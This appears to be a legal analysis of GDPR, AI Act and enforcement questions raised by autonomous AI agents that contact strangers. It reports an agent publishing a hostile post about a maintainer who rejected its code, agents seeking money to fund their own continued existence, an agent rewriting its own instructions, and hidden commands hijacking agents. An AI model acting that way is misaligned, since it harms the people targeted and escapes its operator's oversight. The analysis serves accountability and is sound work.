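The exemption, in Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR, does not define "personal" or "household". Recital 18, part of the preamble, describes exempt activity as having no connection to a professional or commercial activity. It says exempt activity "could include correspondence and the holding of addresses", as well as social networking and other online activity in a personal or household context.

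An agent that finds an address, saves it and sends a letter seems to be doing these things. But a recital can only help to interpret an article, not widen the exemption in it. The phrase "could include" is also more tentative than the wording of the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, which gave correspondence and records of addresses as examples of exclusively personal activity. Under the GDPR's wording, some letters evidently fall outside the exemption, and the only clear test the recital gives is whether a letter has a professional or commercial connection.

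According to the last sentence of recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for private activity. A company that hosts the language model or the agent therefore keeps its own duties even if its customer is exempt.

### How the Court of Justice narrowed the exemption

Most of the settled law on this exemption comes from four rulings of the EU Court of Justice. In all four, the court was interpreting the 1995 directive, whose exemption used the same words as the GDPR's.

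In *Lindqvist* (2003), Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, had made web pages at home for people preparing for confirmation. The pages described her and 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous way, with some names, telephone numbers and hobbies, and mentioned that one colleague had injured a foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist had not asked the colleagues, and took the pages down when she learned that some of them objected. A Swedish court still fined her 4,000 kronor. During her appeal, the Court of Justice held that the exemption covers only activities that are part of people's private or family life, which clearly does not include publishing data on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can read it. The exemption did not apply even though Lindqvist earned nothing from the pages.

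*Ryneš* (2014) extended this to unpublished recordings. After several attacks on his home, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the roof. It recorded the entrance, the public footpath and the front door of the house opposite, and stored the recordings on a hard disk. One recording helped the police identify two suspects. The court held that the exemption did not apply. It stressed the word "purely" and reasoned that a camera covering even part of a public space is "directed outwards" from the private setting of the person using it.

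In the same judgment, the court accepted that correspondence and address books are exempt even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives, which is the most useful point for an agent's operator. It also noted that someone outside the exemption may still have a legitimate interest in the processing, such as protecting their family. Without the exemption, the GDPR's duties apply, but the activity can still be lawful.

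*Jehovan todistajat* (2018), which concerned notes from door-to-door preaching, is the closest case to a letter from an agent. The preachers did not know the people they visited, and they noted people's beliefs and family circumstances to help with later visits. The court found that preaching is directed outwards because it aims to reach people who do not share the preacher's faith. The preachers also passed some of the data to their congregations, which kept lists of people who did not want further visits.

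The court also said in that case that "personal or household" describes the activity of whoever processes the data, not the life of the person the data is about. The exemption therefore depends on whether running the agent was a private activity for its operator, and it makes no difference that the agent wrote to Shevlin about his professional work.

Sergejs Buivids filmed Latvian police officers while he was making a statement at their station, then put the video on YouTube without restricting who could watch it. In *Buivids* (2019), the court followed *Lindqvist* and held that this was not a purely personal activity. But it left the Latvian courts to decide whether he could use the separate rules for journalism, which do not require the publisher to be a professional journalist.

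### Whether a letter to a stranger is private

None of these rulings concerned an ordinary letter to someone the writer had never met, so whether the exemption covers such a letter is open to argument. The answer depends largely on how literally a court reads the phrase "directed outwards".

Taken literally, the test would exclude every letter to a stranger from the exemption, because such a letter goes outside the writer's private circle. The preaching case supports this literal reading. Like the preachers, the agent selected someone and approached them without being asked, and it could keep notes in its memory for a second attempt. Courts also interpret exceptions to data protection law narrowly.

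But a letter to a friend leaves the home too, and the court has said that correspondence is exempt. So directing an activity outside the home can't be enough to lose the exemption. Recital 18 doesn't limit "correspondence" to letters between people who already know each other, though the word could be read that way. People have always written to novelists, politicians and professors they have never met, and most would call a fan letter personal.

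The facts of the preaching case were also more serious than those of a single letter to Shevlin. A community organised the visits, the notes covered religion and family life, and some of the data was passed on to other people. The letter mainly discloses Shevlin's data to Shevlin. The companies that host the model and the mailbox also receive the data, but so does the mail provider when a human writes.

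Another objection applies only to agents. A fan letter is personal because a person wanted to write it, but Yue did not choose Shevlin or write the email. Yue may have learned of it only after it was sent, so it seems odd to call it part of Yue's private life. Shevlin was also dealing with software that nobody was supervising closely, which is worse than getting a letter from an eccentric student.

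This objection has some force, but it is hard to reconcile with the case for making the operator the controller. If the email counts as the operator's act when duties are assigned, it should also count as the operator's act when the exemption is considered. It is better to look at what the operator was doing overall. Running an experimental agent at home for fun is a hobby. Amateur radio also consists largely of contacting strangers and logging the contacts, and it is considered a hobby rather than a profession.

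Legal scholars criticised the exemption long before agents could send email. Wong and Savirimuthu (2008) examined how it applied to the internet in *All or Nothing: This Is the Question?* The title describes the problem well, because someone inside the exemption has no duties under the regulation, while someone just outside it has nearly the same duties as a company. In *Who Is Responsible for Data Processing in Smart Homes?*, Chen, Edwards and colleagues (2020) are concerned that the court has narrowed the exemption while widening the idea of joint control. Together, these changes could turn people into controllers merely because they install connected devices at home.

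The Article 29 Working Party, the regulators' joint body before the EDPB, tried to make the boundary more practical in 2013, while the EU was negotiating the GDPR. It proposed weighing several factors:

- whether the data reaches an indefinite number of people;
- whether the people concerned have any personal or household relationship with the individual handling their data;
- whether the scale and frequency suggest a professional or full-time activity;
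- whether several individuals are acting together in an organised way;
- how badly the processing could affect the people concerned.

Legislators did not put this list into the GDPR, so it is only an old opinion, but it is still useful because it replaces a vague test with checkable facts. The four variants below assume that the operator is an individual in the EU and counts as the controller.

### One private letter

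Suppose the student in Lisbon runs the agent for a weekend. It sends one email about a philosophy paper, and the student shows the records to nobody and then deletes them. The exemption probably applies. The only factor that clearly counts against the student is that they have no relationship with the recipient, and a polite email about published work has little effect on the recipient. The exemption should also cover the three emails that Yue's agent sent.

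This is an inference from rulings on other questions, and a cautious court could decide the opposite. If the exemption does apply, the student needs no lawful basis and does not have to include the privacy notice that Article 14 would otherwise require. The philosopher also has no right under the GDPR to object to the student's use of the data or to demand that the student delete it. Other laws, such as those on harassment, still apply.

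The answer could change if the student ran the agent for a university research project. The university might then be a controller, and even a student working alone would have trouble arguing that a study intended for an academic journal is purely personal. Coursework is harder to classify, because a student who writes the agent for a programming class is not practising a profession but is not acting entirely privately either.

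The agent's research before writing also matters. Reading one paper and the contact page beside it is modest research. If the agent compiled a profile of the philosopher's family, travel and political views, a court would have much more reason to see the activity as resembling Ryneš's camera, even if the final email were just as short. An operator who keeps the logs would find it hard to deny that the profile existed.

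### Three hundred letters

Suppose the agent runs for a month and writes to 300 philosophers. The exemption has no numerical limit, and a couple who send 300 wedding invitations do not become controllers. *Lindqvist* does not settle whether the exemption still applies, because it concerned how many people could see the data, and here each philosopher sees only a letter about their own work.

The number of people contacted still matters as evidence of what kind of activity this is. The couple know their guests, whereas the agent chose its recipients only because they suited its goal. To avoid writing to anyone twice, the agent also needs a list of names, addresses and replies, which closely resembles the notes in the preaching case. The regulators' factors of scale and relationship now both count against the operator.

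The exemption therefore probably does not cover 300 letters to strangers. The operator would need a lawful basis for each use of an address and would face the same problems of necessity and balance as Sage. This conclusion would be weaker if the recipients had a connection with the operator. For example, a chess player whose agent writes to 300 members of the player's club is closer to the couple with the invitations.

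The exemption doesn't end at a fixed number of letters, which is awkward for an operator whose agent decides how many to send. The operator could go to bed when the agent has sent one letter and wake up to find it has sent 80. A cap on outgoing messages would give the operator some control over this, and would be evidence that they had planned a small private experiment and not a campaign.

After Shevlin posted about the first email, other agents that had seen the post wrote to him with follow-up questions. If 300 hobbyists each send one letter, each may be exempt, even though the philosopher receives as many letters as if one operator had sent them all. The regulators' factor of organised activity would apply to a group that planned the letters together, but not to people who happened to have the same idea.

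### Letters with published transcripts

In the third variant, the student puts the agent's records, including the letter, the reply and the address, on a public website. This is the clearest of the four variants. Under *Lindqvist* and *Buivids*, the exemption does not cover making personal data available to an indefinite number of people, and it does not matter that the student has few readers or earns no money.

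Courts have applied this rule even to disputes within families. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to remove photographs of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest after their mother objected. The court could not rule out that strangers could see the photographs, so it was not satisfied that the exemption applied.

Publication can also affect whether the earlier steps are exempt. In the preaching case, the court looked at whether the purpose of an activity was to make the data available to an unrestricted number of people. If the student intended from the start to publish everything, the agent collected the address partly for publication, and the search and the letter would probably fall outside the exemption too. If the student only decided to publish after receiving an interesting reply, the letter might remain exempt even though the publication was not.

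The student could avoid the problem by sharing the records with a few friends behind a password. Removing names might also work, but only if nobody could identify the philosopher from what was left. If a transcript discusses the argument of *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*, anyone with a search engine can find out that Shevlin wrote the paper. The reply needs particular care, because the philosopher wrote it to one correspondent and may have said things they would not say in public.

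An agent with web access and its own site may also publish an account of its correspondence without asking the operator, because doing so seems to help with its goal. The operator could then lose the exemption for that publication without having decided to publish anything. Leaving the post online after discovering it would be the operator's own decision, and much harder to excuse.

An operator who publishes because the public should know how agents behave can also invoke freedom of expression. EU countries must reconcile data protection with that freedom, including for journalism and academic work, and *Buivids* shows that an amateur can benefit from this. But the court also warned that not everything on the internet is journalism. The operator would have a much stronger claim for a well-edited article about the experiment than for an automatic feed of every message.

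### A freelancer looking for clients

The exemption does not apply when a freelance translator tells an agent to find clients, even if the translator works alone at home, the agent picks the recipient, and it sends only one email. Recital 18 excludes anything connected with a professional or commercial activity, and looking for paid work is a central part of freelancing. The anti-spam rules on direct marketing also become relevant.

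Cases where the agent itself decides to look for money are less clear. Bronsdon (2026) recounts in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’* that in September 2026 Shevlin received an email from a "12 days old" agent called Pip, which was looking for freelance work to pay for its token budget. Pip ran on iLands, a platform whose agents can accept commissions. According to Faisal, Pip offered Shevlin a daily diary entry for $25. Another agent had asked the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord to help fund its continued existence.

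An agent cannot own money, so somebody else has to pay for its model. If a customer's $25 covers a bill that the operator would otherwise pay, the operator gains from the sale, even if they say the agent was only trying to support itself. Regular offers of paid work therefore probably have a commercial connection, whoever thought of them. It is less clear that a single request for a donation does, since a private person can ask a stranger for money without running a business.

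A small sale does not always end the exemption either. Someone who writes to one neighbour about selling an old bicycle is still managing a household. The operator has a weaker claim to the exemption if the offers are repeated, if the agent advertises a service, or if the operator set the agent up on a platform meant for commissions.

Mixed motives are likely to be common. A student may run an agent mostly for fun but hope that the project impresses employers, and may put a link to a portfolio under each letter. On a strict reading of recital 18, the student would lose the exemption, because the recital requires that the activity have no professional connection at all. A court would probably overlook a vague hope of a better career, but it would have difficulty ignoring a link that invites recipients to hire the student.

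### The AI Act's duty to disclose an AI

Article 2(10) of the EU's AI Act exempts people who use an AI system in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from the duties of deployers. The wording resembles that of the GDPR's household exemption, but the two exemptions may not have the same limits. The freelancer loses both, while a hobbyist who publishes transcripts loses the GDPR's exemption because of *Lindqvist* but may keep the AI Act's.

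This exclusion has limited effect on an email from an agent, because the main duty of disclosure falls on providers, not deployers. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It is rarely obvious from a fluent email, particularly one signed with a human name.

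A provider is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A company that sells a finished assistant is plainly a provider. The developer of a model does not become the provider of an agent just because someone else built the agent on that model. Developers of free, open-source agent software cannot rely on the Act's general exception for such software when it comes to Article 50, which the exception does not cover.

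The Act may impose more duties on hobbyists who write their own agents than on those who download one. It defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Read literally, this could mean that a student in Lisbon who writes 306 lines of code and runs them at home is a provider. Article 2(10) would not help the student, because it removes only the duties of deployers. A hobbyist who used somebody else's agent in the same way would be only a deployer, so Article 2(10) would apply.

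Legislators probably did not intend this result. The student could argue that a private script does not go into service under anyone's name or trademark, or that a general-purpose agent was never "intended" to interact with strangers. The second argument is weak if the student gave the agent a mailbox. No court appears to have considered either argument. The simplest course for the student is to make the software add a line to every message stating that an AI wrote it, which is more reliable than asking the model to mention it.

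The duty in Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act, mainly the rules on high-risk systems, but not this duty. Yue's agent wrote to Shevlin more than five months before that date, so the duty did not apply to its email, which would probably have complied anyway. Article 50(5) requires clear information no later than the first interaction, and a plain statement in the second paragraph of a first email seems sufficient, though the first line would be safer.

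Deployers have separate duties under Article 50(4) for deepfakes and for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A private email to one person is neither, so even a company that deploys an agent has no duty under that paragraph to label it.

Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, though a regulator would have little reason to pursue a student over a few polite letters. Article 50 also gives recipients less information than Article 14 of the GDPR does. A provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but the message does not have to name the operator. The Cognita email disclosed that it came from an AI, but Berg still had no way to find out who was running it.

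## The anonymous operator of the MJ Rathbun agent and the reach of enforcement

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The agent's operator later explained anonymously what had happened. To fine such an operator, a regulator must identify them, establish that its law applies to them, and show that they were at fault.

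### The attack and the operator's explanation

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts without asking permission for each step. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a minor performance improvement to the library, and Shambaugh closed the proposal, according to Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution* says he was following a policy that required human contributors.

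The agent replied with a comment that tagged Shambaugh's account and linked to a new post on its own blog. It had searched his past contributions for material and accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

The comment is comparable to an unsolicited email, since an account name is also a way to reach someone. The 1,100-word post could do more damage because anyone could read it. Because the post was public, the household exemption would probably not protect the operator.

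The operator came forward six days after the attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator's description of a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent also had to blog about its work so that the operator could follow it without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the complaints began, they told the agent to "act more professional".

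The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and to champion free speech. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame. It included an instruction not to be unpleasant and contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

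### Doubts about the agent's autonomy

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

The activity log supports the first explanation. Shambaugh found from GitHub's records that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He also thinks it researched and wrote its long posts faster than a human could. The operator's own post reads differently, with spelling mistakes and a more wandering argument.

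But the log shows only that a program was running, not who chose the target, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours. The operator is also anonymous, so nobody can check their account, and they could have invented the personality file. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it.

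Shambaugh argues that an agent's exact degree of autonomy matters little to the people it targets. It also matters little for deciding who the controller is, which is probably the operator either way. It matters more for a fine, because an operator who ordered the attack acted intentionally, while one who ignored the agent was at most negligent.

### Who could identify the operator

The operator had made themselves hard to trace. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several developers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. PPC Land points out that enforcement against OpenClaw users will depend on whether regulators can identify a controller.

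GitHub is the obvious place to start looking for the operator, because it hosted the agent's account and, judging by the web address, its blog. It probably has the email address behind the account and the IP addresses used to access it. GitHub's terms allow accounts for software only if a human accepts the terms, provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for the account. But the email address may be a throwaway, and if the operator connected through a privacy service, the IP addresses would identify only that service.

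A model developer may have payment details, which are harder to fake, but the published post doesn't identify the customer whose account was used to generate it. The developer would have to search its logs for matching passages, and developers often delete such logs within weeks. If the operator runs an open model on their own computer, the developer has no logs.

An agent's email provider may hold a recovery phone number and login records. This doesn't help if the agent runs its own mail server, as the one that wrote to Bruce Schneier did. The best lead is then probably the company that rents out the server, because somebody has to pay it.

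Regulators can demand information that identifies an operator. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a supervisory authority order controllers and processors, including most hosts and mail providers, to provide any information it needs for its work. British law goes further, because section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets the ICO require information from any person when it investigates a suspected breach. The ICO can also use this power to determine whether an individual's processing is purely personal or household activity, so an operator can't stop it from asking a host for their name by claiming the household exemption.

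These powers are much weaker across borders. A regulator can serve an order on a large American company's European office, but a small American host with no European office may ignore one.

Recipients can also ask a court to help identify the operator. In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask for a subpoena that requires the host to identify the account holder. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many courts first require evidence of a valid claim. English courts can order a company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, under a rule from the 1973 *Norwich Pharmacal* case.

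Shambaugh's most likely claim in an American court would be defamation, which requires a false statement of fact. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, questioned whether the post contained any. Calling someone a gatekeeper is mostly an opinion. But Shambaugh says the agent's posts included obvious factual hallucinations, and one of those could support a claim if it damaged his reputation. The recipient of a polite thank-you note would have no comparable claim, so an American court would be unlikely to unmask its sender.

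Shambaugh got a response without using any legal power, by publicly inviting the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove that they controlled the agent, they could send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would not reveal who they were, so it would not help anyone serve a fine.

He also found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them private, because he thought a witch hunt would be unproductive. That restraint seems wise, because some commenters expected the operator to receive death threats if named. A regulator that learns the name can investigate without publishing it, which is a good reason to prefer an official inquiry to amateur detective work.

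### Where the operator lives

Whether the GDPR applies to the Rathbun operator depends heavily on where the operator is based. Article 3(1) covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, whatever the nationality or residence of the people whose data is processed. If the operator lived in Lisbon, a programmer in the United States could therefore complain to the Portuguese data protection authority.

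Under the GDPR's preamble, an "establishment" requires only the real exercise of an activity through stable arrangements. Although the word suggests a business, a person who lives in Lisbon and runs the agent from a spare bedroom there probably meets that test. This is an inference, since the leading cases concern companies.

If the operator lives outside the EU, the GDPR applies under Article 3(2) only to processing related to offering goods or services to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour there. A thank-you letter doesn't offer goods or services, but a sales pitch to a dentist in Milan could qualify as an offer, particularly if the agent had set out to find customers in Italy.

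Whether a single email involves monitoring is less obvious, because the agent has to look someone up before writing. Under the EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope, processing the data of someone in the EU is not enough by itself, and not all online collection or analysis counts as monitoring. A regulator has to consider why the controller wanted the data, and especially whether it then analysed or profiled the person's behaviour. On this reading, looking up one address to send one compliment is probably not monitoring.

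The EDPB also applies Article 3 to each processing activity, not to the operator as a whole. An American operator could be outside the GDPR when the agent sends a compliment, but come under it when the agent starts tracking what a list of German programmers post each day.

### Clearview AI and the meaning of monitoring

The leading British case on monitoring concerns Clearview AI, an American company that copies photographs of faces from the public internet. Its customers, mostly police forces and security agencies, upload a picture of someone and receive matching images with links to their sources. In May 2022 the UK regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. A lower tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, because Clearview served foreign law enforcement and security agencies.

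The regulator won its appeal in October 2025. In *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that monitoring can include automatically collecting, sorting and storing data with a view to profiling people later, even if another organisation does the profiling. It also held that the law applied to Clearview because the company's processing was related to its customers' monitoring.

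The judges rejected Clearview's argument that monitoring requires something active, such as watching or scrutinising. They accepted an example from the regulator's barrister of a hotel that leaves a camera recording people in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring those people even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could view it. The judges also warned against interpreting the law in terms of older methods of surveillance that needed human involvement.

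By this reasoning, an operator can monitor someone without reading anything the agent collects. The Rathbun operator could not rebut a claim of monitoring by saying that only the software had studied Shambaugh's contributions.

But the ruling doesn't mean that every lookup counts as monitoring. Clearview had collected tens of billions of images, and its crawlers kept adding new ones of the same people. The judges also found the EDPB's guidelines helpful, including their emphasis on purpose. An agent that saves one address to send one letter is not building a record of anyone's behaviour.

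The Rathbun attack is harder to classify. Suppose its target had been a programmer in Manchester. The agent would have researched that person's past conduct, interpreted it as evidence of hypocrisy and published the result. The Court of Appeal considered similar facts in *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), which concerned an American news site's articles about a British claimant. It thought that merely assembling data about someone's behaviour might not be monitoring, but that assembling, analysing and sorting such data and then publishing articles arguably was. "Arguable" is a low standard, because the court was only deciding whether the claim could proceed.

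The operator's best reply would be that monitoring implies a specific purpose, as the EDPB says, and that they had none concerning this programmer. A court might accept this for a single incident, but would be less likely to if the agent kept files on how individual maintainers had treated its code, because the operator would then have a system that records people's behaviour for later use.

The law could still change, because the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission on 19 December 2025 to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The appeal was still the latest development in March 2026, when the law firm Ashfords discussed the case in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). The Upper Tribunal also sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine itself was justified.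 British rulings don't bind courts in the EU, although this one interpreted the EU's regulation as well as the UK's.

Establishing jurisdiction doesn't guarantee payment either. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying with the first decision, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. If regulators struggle to enforce orders against a well-known company abroad, they are unlikely to try very hard to collect a few hundred euros from a hobbyist in the United States.

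### When releasing an agent is negligent

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that EU regulators can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. The case arose after Berlin's data protection authority fined a housing company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data too long. The standard is fairly easy to meet, because a controller is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR.

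Whether an agent's operator was negligent depends on what the operator had to foresee. The Rathbun operator could fairly say that hardly anyone would have predicted the attack, since Shambaugh himself calls it the first of its kind and the agent's personality file was mild. If negligence required foreseeing a hostile essay about a named programmer, the operator would have a decent defence.

But the GDPR breach would be using and publishing someone's data without a lawful basis or proper notice, which was much easier to foresee. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, to document its dealings on GitHub, where it dealt with named people, and not to ask before responding. The operator could therefore have predicted that the agent would publish things about maintainers that no human had checked, even if the tone was a surprise.

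The same reasoning applies to email. An operator who gives an agent a mailbox and a goal that involves other people should expect it to look up their addresses and write to them. An operator who asks an agent to sort photographs, and has no reason to think it can send email, is in a much better position if it does.

Several commenters on Hacker News considered the operator negligent. One pointed out the double standard of keeping the agent away from the operator's own accounts and data while thinking that the worst it could do to maintainers was waste their time until they blocked it. Isolating the agent suggests that the operator knew it might misbehave. A regulator should be careful with this argument, though, because isolating an agent is good security practice, and operators who take that precaution should not be easier to fine than those who take none.

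It is unclear whether the operator or the agent wrote the most combative lines in the personality file. OpenClaw's default version includes an instruction for the agent to update the file, and the operator said they did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. The operator was at fault either for writing a careless instruction or for letting the agent rewrite its own instructions without checking the result. The second mistake is easier to excuse in a beginner, but a regulator could reasonably call either one negligent.

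The operator's conduct after the attack is the hardest to defend. Once they knew about the complaints, they could have shut down the agent and removed the post. Instead, they sent the agent one short message and left it running. An operator can revoke an agent's passwords or switch it off, so the agent was wrong to write in a GitHub comment that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. Leaving the post online with full knowledge of its contents looks more intentional than negligent.

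In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which was not a data protection case, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. CIPPIC's *When AI Agents Go Rogue on Your Machine*, an opinion piece from a Canadian law clinic, concludes that organisations answer for the agents they deploy, although the traditional law of agency fits such software poorly. *Moffatt* is a limited comparison, however, because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, and a hobbyist may owe none to a stranger who maintains software.

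In Britain, someone who appeals against a data protection fine has to persuade the tribunal that it should not stand. One reason for this rule, the Upper Tribunal noted, is that the person appealing usually knows the facts and the regulator doesn't. An operator who blames the agent but has deleted its logs would therefore find it hard to persuade the tribunal.

### Regulators' warnings to private users

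Regulators' public warnings also affect what an operator can claim not to have known. On 12 February 2026, the day after the date on the attack, the Dutch data protection authority warned against using OpenClaw and similar agents on systems that hold sensitive data. According to PPC Land, the authority called such agents a "Trojan Horse" and reported that about a fifth of OpenClaw's plug-ins appeared to contain malware. It asked parents to check whether their children had installed such software at home, and said that both individual users and organisations remain responsible for complying with the GDPR.

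Most of this warning is about protecting users from their own agents. It describes how hidden commands in a web page or email can take over an agent and give an attacker access to the user's accounts. The Rathbun operator would not have learned from it that an agent might attack a stranger.

Advice from Spain's regulator in October 2026 is more relevant. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a list of ten recommendations for ordinary users, says users may be responsible for actions they have allowed an agent to take. It suggests telling the agent whom it may write to and when it must stop and ask. It also recommends turning on confirmation for sending and publishing, and reading what one approves instead of pressing "approve all". The AEPD's warning against permanent authorisations made the headline of Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

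The AEPD also says that written limits guide an agent but don't replace technical permissions. An operator who types "do not email strangers" but leaves the mailbox connected has done only part of what the AEPD recommends. The AEPD also reminds users that their own permission doesn't let them use other people's data however they like. When an agent writes on someone's behalf, the recipient should not be confused about who is acting.

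None of this guidance is binding, and ignoring it isn't automatically negligent. But a Spanish hobbyist whose agent sends 200 emails in 2027 that the hobbyist hasn't read will find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected the hobbyist to require confirmation before sending. The argument would have been stronger in February 2026, when little such guidance existed.

### Penalties for individuals

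Regulators can fine individuals as well as companies under the GDPR. Under recital 148, a regulator may issue a reprimand instead if the breach is minor or if a fine would be a disproportionate burden on an individual. A reprimand is a formal finding that someone broke the law, with no fine attached. It is probably the most severe outcome a hobbyist can expect if their agent has sent a few polite emails outside the household exemption. If a regulator does fine an individual, it should consider the person's finances and the general level of income in the country (recital 150).

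Regulators have fined private individuals over emails they sent. In 2019 the data protection authority in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt made a man pay about €2,600, including costs, for disclosing people's email addresses, not for writing to strangers. Each of his emails to politicians, journalists and businesses showed its recipients the personal addresses of more than 100 others.

An agent could easily repeat this mistake by putting 50 programmers' addresses in the "To" field. The operator can prevent it by configuring the mail tool to accept only one recipient per message, which is more reliable than telling the agent to be discreet.

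In 2025 the ICO fined a sole trader £200,000 for sending nearly a million spam texts, many of them to people in debt. A sole trader is personally liable for a fine, so the case shows that the ICO will pursue an individual for a large sum. In most other ways the case differs from that of a hobbyist's agent. The texts were marketing, so they fell under the anti-spam rules, which probably don't cover a letter that promotes nothing. There were also thousands of times more texts than the few hundred messages from the AI Village.

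No regulator or court is widely known to have punished an individual for messages that an AI agent chose to send. No fine or lawsuit against the agent's operator appears in the published accounts of the Rathbun case. Agents of this kind are new and investigations often take years, so the absence of penalties doesn't show that such operators are immune. For now, predictions about penalties have to rely on cases in which a human decided to send the messages.

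### Compensation for the recipient

Recipients can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, without waiting for a regulator. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made such claims easier in a case about Facebook. Strangers had collected data on about 533 million users, including phone numbers, and published it online. The court held that losing control of personal data can itself be damage, even without misuse or further harm. It suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation.

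In January 2025, the same court rejected a €500 claim from a customer who had received one advertising email without consenting to it. The sender had not passed the address to anyone else, so the customer had not lost control of it, and he had not shown any other damage. A German court would probably treat one unwanted letter from an agent the same way. The recipient would have a better case if the agent had also published the address in its logs.

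The attack on Shambaugh fits neither ruling well. His contributions to matplotlib were already public, so he lost little control over them when the agent quoted them. Distress and damage to his reputation would be stronger grounds. In a Hacker News comment that is evidently his, he wrote that the affair had "completely upended" his life, but that he did not expect lasting damage because he had responded quickly and most people had supported him. That statement would probably reduce an award.

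English law is less generous about loss of control. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that loss of control alone did not justify compensation under the statute that preceded the GDPR. Claimants can still recover for distress. In either country, a claimant needs a named defendant, and few people would pay a lawyer to identify an operator to recover €100.

### Suspending the account

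A host can often stop an agent much faster than a regulator can, and without knowing who the operator is. GitHub could have disabled the Rathbun account and its blog together, since it appears to have hosted both. A mail provider can close a mailbox, and a model developer can cut off a customer, which stops every agent that depends on that customer's account.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosts to let anyone report content they consider illegal, and a host that does nothing about a sufficiently precise report can be liable. The Act also requires larger online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. A single rude essay would not meet that standard, but a host can apply its own, stricter terms. People in Europe can also ask search engines to remove a page from the results for their name, even if the page stays online.

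Suspension has limits. The Rathbun operator used models from several developers, so losing access to one would have been a minor inconvenience. Operators can also run many agents at once, so closing one account does little to stop them. CIPPIC reports that when a security flaw exposed the database of Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers found 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, or about 88 each on average.

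Suspension by a host can also be unfair. A host that reacts to every complaint may shut down a harmless agent because somebody dislikes AI, and a hobbyist has fewer ways to challenge a suspension than a regulator's decision. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators, and would require platforms to enforce them. This would make suspension more accurate, because a host could act against the person instead of one account. It would also end anonymity for operators whose agents have done nothing wrong.

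Deleting an account can destroy evidence needed for a later complaint. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent, but he asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain. A recipient who intends to complain to a regulator should save the message with its full technical headers, and ask the host to disable the account and preserve its records.
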